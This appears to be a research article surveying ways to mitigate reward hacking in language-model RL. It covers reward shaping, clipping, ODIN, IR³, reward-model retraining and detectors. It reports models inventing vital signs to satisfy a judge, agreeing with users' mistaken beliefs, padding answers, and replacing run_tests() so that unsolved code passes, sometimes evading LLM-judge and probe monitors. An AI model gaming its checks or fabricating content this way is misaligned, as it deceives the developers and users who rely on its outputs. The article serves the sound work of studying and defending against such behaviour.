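In the team's first test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger Qwen model judged whether the notes were complete. The judge gave credit for vital signs even when the smaller model had made them up. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and several other figures, and the judge gave it full marks.

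GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, stood in for the medical experts. For each method of choosing notes, another OpenAI model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labeled notes, and the team then trained the writer with DPO. After 128 updates, 19.8% of the notes contained at least three invented vital signs when the labeled notes came from the original model, compared with 1.0% for envelope sampling. The rate before training was 1.6%. The 95% interval for the 19.8% figure is 4.7% to 42.2%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The team used a DPO coefficient of 0.1 for all the models, and this did not stop the fabrication by itself.

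But most of this benefit may come from labeling ordinary samples from the temporary model trained on the uncorrected judge, without the envelope's weights. The team also tried this simpler method, and the table gives the results after 64 updates.

| Source of labeled notes | Quality (0–1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.72 |
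| Model trained on the judge | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.56 |
| Envelope sampling | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.62 |

The simpler method, which did at least as well on every measure, resembles the usual practice of retraining a reward model on the latest policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues' formula also gave reason to expect that such retraining would help. The two methods had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common, so the test could not show much difference between them.

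The second test used trivia questions and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user's mistaken beliefs. The policy could choose only between the correct answer and the user's wrong one, so the team could calculate the optimal policy exactly. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels drawn from the original model's answers, the error rate was still 33.5%. It fell to 4.8% with labels drawn from the answers of the model optimized against the judge, and to 2.1% with envelope sampling.

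Envelope sampling had a much clearer advantage in simulations where the judge overrated four rare responses by different amounts. The model optimized on the judge mostly produced the most overrated response, so labeling its outputs corrected that error and missed the other three. After 64 labels, envelope sampling had removed nearly all the regret, while the simpler method had removed little. However, in a typical version of this case, the accept-or-reject procedure would have needed about 13 million samples to accept one. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose training a model to produce the envelope distribution directly. This worked in their small simulations with suitable optimizers, but they have not shown that it works for language models.

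Developers also have to choose how far the true reward might be from the judge's score, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this assumption. In the simulations, the team set the distance using the true reward. If developers set it too low, the method chooses almost the same responses as the simpler one, so it can miss those that the judge overrates less strongly. If they set it too high, the method uses more of the labels on harmless responses, and experts need more time to find the harmful ones.

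## Is it better to change the reward itself?

Developers can also correct the reward so that a hack no longer scores higher than an honest response. A KL penalty discourages every change from the reference policy, including changes the designers want, whereas a corrected reward lets the policy move freely. In the earlier example with an ordinary response, a good one and a one-in-a-thousand hack, no KL coefficient gave a true reward above about 0.43. If the developer lowers the hack's proxy reward from 5 to its true value of −1, the true reward reaches 0.76 at β = 0.5 and exceeds 0.99 at β = 0.1.

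*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a case where a small correction to the reward was enough. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short biographies. The reward combined scores for the number of factual claims, the share of claims supported by a Wikipedia excerpt, and writing quality. When the number of claims had double weight, the model invented details, and the supported share fell from 23% before training to 11%. With equal weights and the same KL penalty, the share rose to 49%.

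### Limiting how much a score can earn

A developer who doesn't know which scores are wrong can still limit how high any score can be. The simplest method is clipping, which replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. This rules out the failure with heavy-tailed errors, because a very rare response can no longer add much to the average reward.

The ceiling has to be close to the score of a good response. In the three-response example, a ceiling of 1 gives the hack the same score as the good response, and true reward approaches 0.99 as β falls to zero. With a ceiling of 3, the hack still makes up about 99% of outputs at β = 0.2. In *ODIN*'s tests, a suitable ceiling improved the win score for responses of about the original length, but finding it took careful tuning.

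Smooth functions can reduce extreme scores without a sharp cutoff. Two of them use the sigmoid function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at zero. Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid version in 2024:

ln s(r − r₀)

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the function with r₀ set to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. Raising a response from five points below r₀ to four points below adds 0.99 to the training reward, but raising it from four points above to five points above adds 0.01. Training therefore rewards improving bad responses more than making good ones score even higher.

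Fu and colleagues' own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the sigmoid directly:

s(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the usual model of noisy choice, this is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference one. By default, PAR averages this value over ten reference responses, though one was enough for good results.

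In the three-response example, with the ordinary response as the reference, PAR gives the ordinary response 0.5, the good one 0.73 and the hack 0.99. This reduces the hack's advantage over the ordinary response from five times the good response's advantage to about twice. The true reward at the best β rises from 0.43 to about 0.76. But the hack still has the highest score, so it becomes more common than the good response once β falls below about 0.046.

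The sigmoid does much less against moderate hacks. Suppose an ordinary response scores 0, a padded answer scores 1.5, and a better, shorter answer scores 1. The padded answer's advantage over the ordinary response is 1.5 times the better answer's advantage before the sigmoid is applied, and still 1.4 times afterward. No function that always rises with the score can rank the better answer above the padded one.

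Fu and colleagues compared several methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the original model after one pass over the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Training reward | Win rate | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 |
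| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling was one standard deviation above the running average score, so the ceiling could rise with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling did reduce hacking in another of the team's tests.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sigmoid's shape, because all the runs used β = 0.005 and shrinking the rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising β. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1, which preserves their relative gaps apart from changes in the running minimum and maximum, did almost as well as PAR. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 without any shaping also improved the win rate. A comparison at equal KL would show how much the shape adds.

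PAR also prevented collapses in Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on a second dataset. Qwen3-4B did not collapse when trained on the unchanged reward, and PAR brought little benefit. The effect was also smaller with GRPO, which has no *critic*, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Fu and colleagues think much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping the critic stable when rewards would otherwise become very large.

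The PAR paper acknowledges that the method does little to improve the best checkpoint in a run. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training. The training reward also levels off during that period, so the developer can use it to decide when to stop, without an outside judge.

### Limiting each part of a reward

A single ceiling is too crude for a reward that adds up several scores. For example, a chatbot's reward might combine relevance and detail, where more detail helps only up to a point. Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, stops raising each score once higher values no longer mean better responses. The policy can then keep getting more relevant after it has added enough detail. A KL penalty can't do this because it restrains both kinds of change.

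Developers can enforce such limits by giving each component an adjustable weight. The training code lowers the weight when the component's average passes its limit and raises it again when the average falls. Because the limits apply to averages, a policy could still meet a limit on detail by mixing very long answers with very short ones. Developers also need an independent measure of quality to find where each component stops being useful.

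### Separating length from quality

If developers already know that a reward model favours long answers, they can try to remove that preference from the model. *ODIN* gives the reward model two scoring layers, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). During training on preference data, the sum of the two scores has to predict which response people preferred. An additional loss separates their roles:

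|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

where corr is the correlation across a batch of responses. Minimizing this loss pushes the quality score toward zero correlation with length and the length score toward perfect correlation. Another term keeps the weights of the two layers at right angles to each other, so that they use different information. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

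The ODIN team trained this reward model on 22,065 comparisons. On test data, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the quality score. The quality score predicted people's preferences almost as accurately as the ordinary model, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

The quality score still favors longer responses, despite its low correlation with length. When people preferred the shorter of two responses, the quality score agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Together with the other reported accuracies, this implies that the quality score ranked the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, down from 78% for the ordinary model. People preferred the longer response in 66%. The remaining preference may be due to the loss, which measures correlation across responses to different prompts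 and treats preferred and rejected responses separately. It therefore never directly compares two responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison reinforcement learning depends on.

Policies trained on the quality score still had higher win scores than those trained on an ordinary reward model at average lengths of 210 tokens or more. This was true for both algorithms tested, even though the team had used clipping, a length penalty and more tuning with the ordinary reward model. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's responses to those of models with similar average lengths.

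Fu and colleagues got a very different result. In their runs, ODIN's responses grew to four times their original length and almost never won a comparison. The base model, dataset and amount of training all differed from those in the original paper, so the reason is unclear. But their result shows that separating out length is not a general defence against reward hacking, and may not even control length in a new setting.

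### Finding the hack in a trained model

ODIN's designers had to decide in advance to correct for length. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead start with a model that has already learned to hack and try to infer what training rewarded. They use the formula for the optimal policy, which implies that a response has become more common relative to others only if its reward was higher.

The method has four steps:

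1. For each prompt, sample one response from the trained model and four from the original model. Train a new network to give the trained model's response the highest score. The network's score is an estimate of the reward.
2. Use a *sparse autoencoder* to split that score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active for any response. Some features might correspond to repetition or to a standard phrase for refusing a request.
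3. Give the system 100 to 500 examples of known hacks. Flag any feature that adds at least two standard deviations more to their scores than it usually adds.
4. Retrain the model on the reward without the flagged features, or with a penalty on them.

The first step, reconstructing the reward, worked well in tests where the team knew the actual reward. Across five reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. But if training changed the model for reasons unrelated to the reward, the network will wrongly assign reward to those changes too.

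For length hacks, the method flagged 22 features, which covered elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The table shows how retraining affected two other kinds of hack. The first two columns come from a test with a gold reward model, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Training | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused |
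|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| IR³, flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| IR³, flagged features penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

Penalizing the flagged features worked best, and the model also became slightly better at refusing harmful requests. However, IR³ had labelled examples of each hack, which a KL penalty doesn't use. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less useful against unanticipated hacks. The corrected reward also comes from a learned network, so longer training against it could expose new errors.

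### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue training. This helps because the policy produces the examples the reward model needs. In the three-response example, a sample of 100 responses from the reference policy has less than a 10% chance of including a hack. After training at β = 1, hacks make up 8.9% of outputs, so a sample of 100 includes about nine.

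The best evidence so far is Dandapanthula and colleagues' test on clinical notes, where labels from a model trained against the judge nearly eliminated notes with several invented vital signs. The test used a single correction, but real training might need many because each retrained reward model can have new errors.

*ODIN* notes that this process is costly and relies on good labels. New labels would not have corrected Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models, because the labelers preferred copied sentences.

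### Penalizing and filtering hacks in code

Pass/fail tests already limit the reward, so clipping can't separate a hack from a real solution. Developers have to fix the tests or detect the hacks. Wong and colleagues built an open benchmark for comparing ways to detect hacks. In it, Qwen3-4B has to solve medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website for coding practice. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the program. If the program defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests.

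In an early version of the benchmark, trained models replaced the tests instead of solving the problem in about 79% of evaluations. In another 14%, they solved the problem and also replaced the tests. The original model almost never replaced the tests. In the 2026 version, the model learned to hack in all ten training runs without a detector.

Those ten runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Passing the tests earned 3 points, so the optimal policy would multiply the odds of passing by e³⁰⁰⁰. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a much stronger penalty would have worked.

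A detector can change the reward in two ways. A *penalty* subtracts points from flagged programs, which discourages the model from writing them. A *filter* removes flagged programs from training, so the model doesn't learn from them. If the detector misses a hack, the hack keeps its full reward under either method.

How accurate a detector has to be depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose a detector with accuracy a catches that share of hacks and wrongly flags a share 1 − a of honest attempts, and each flag costs 3 points. Programs also earn 0.5 points if they compile. On average, a hack then earns

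3.5 − 3a

An honest attempt that succeeds with probability h earns

0.5 + 3h − 3(1 − a)

Honest attempts earn more than hacks when the detector's accuracy, a, is greater than 1 − h/2, where h is the share of problems the model solves. If the model solves 35% of problems, 90% accuracy is enough, because a hack earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. If it solves only 2%, the detector has to be more than 99% accurate.

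This may help explain why easier problems reduced hacking. Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, which raised the original model's success rate from 20% to 49%. Among runs without a detector, the share that hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training changed that share very little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

With a perfect detector, both methods worked in the early version of the benchmark. Penalties kept hacking near zero, and filtering kept it to 0.9%. The 2026 tests used realistic detectors, either a large language model as judge or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With penalties from these detectors, models still learned to hack in most runs, and they ended up solving about as many problems as before training. Filtering with the judge was no better, and models also hacked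 in some runs that filtered with the probe. A model trained against any detector may learn to hack in ways the detector misses.

Models trained with penalties from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained with penalties from the weaker Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, although the two judges had been similarly accurate before training. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more reliably but could stop the model from learning. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended with almost no correct programs.

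Detectors worked better on medical questions, where the model earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. With a lower flagging threshold, easier questions, and either a stronger judge or a filter based on the probe, the rate of wrong agreement fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level reached by removing the half credit. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also reports encouraging results from the coding and medical tasks. Its best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. However, results varied widely between training runs, so those from a few runs may not be reliable.

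Developers can also vary how a detected hack affects training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares two ways of reducing a suspected hack's influence in a similar coding task. Scaling down the influence, mainly when the hack's reward was high, worked better than subtracting a fixed amount. Hacks that score near zero need little correction because they change the model less than high-scoring ones do.

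### Changing what the model learns from a hack

Inoculation prompting leaves the reward for hacking in place but adds a prompt, used only during training, instructing the model to exploit the loophole or permitting it to do so. This is meant to teach the model to hack when asked rather than whenever it can. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as tying the unwanted behaviour to prompts that won't appear in normal use.

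We should therefore distinguish between two possible benefits of inoculation prompting, less hacking once the instruction is gone and less misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. The evidence for the second comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that inoculation prompting reduced the spread of misalignment from hacking. A model can still hack its coding tasks even if it behaves well elsewhere.

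Evidence on whether inoculation reduces hacking itself is mixed. On an early version of the Qwen3-4B benchmark, some inoculated runs had low hacking rates after the team removed the instruction, while others learned to hack almost all the time. The prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

In the arithmetic puzzles of *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction to hack. They also tried subtracting a fixed penalty for each detected hack, which brought hacking below 20%. The penalties worked more slowly but preserved more of the model's ability to solve the puzzles. With inoculation prompting, that ability fell early in training and only partly recovered. One likely reason is that a model following the instruction gets less practice at solving the puzzles honestly.
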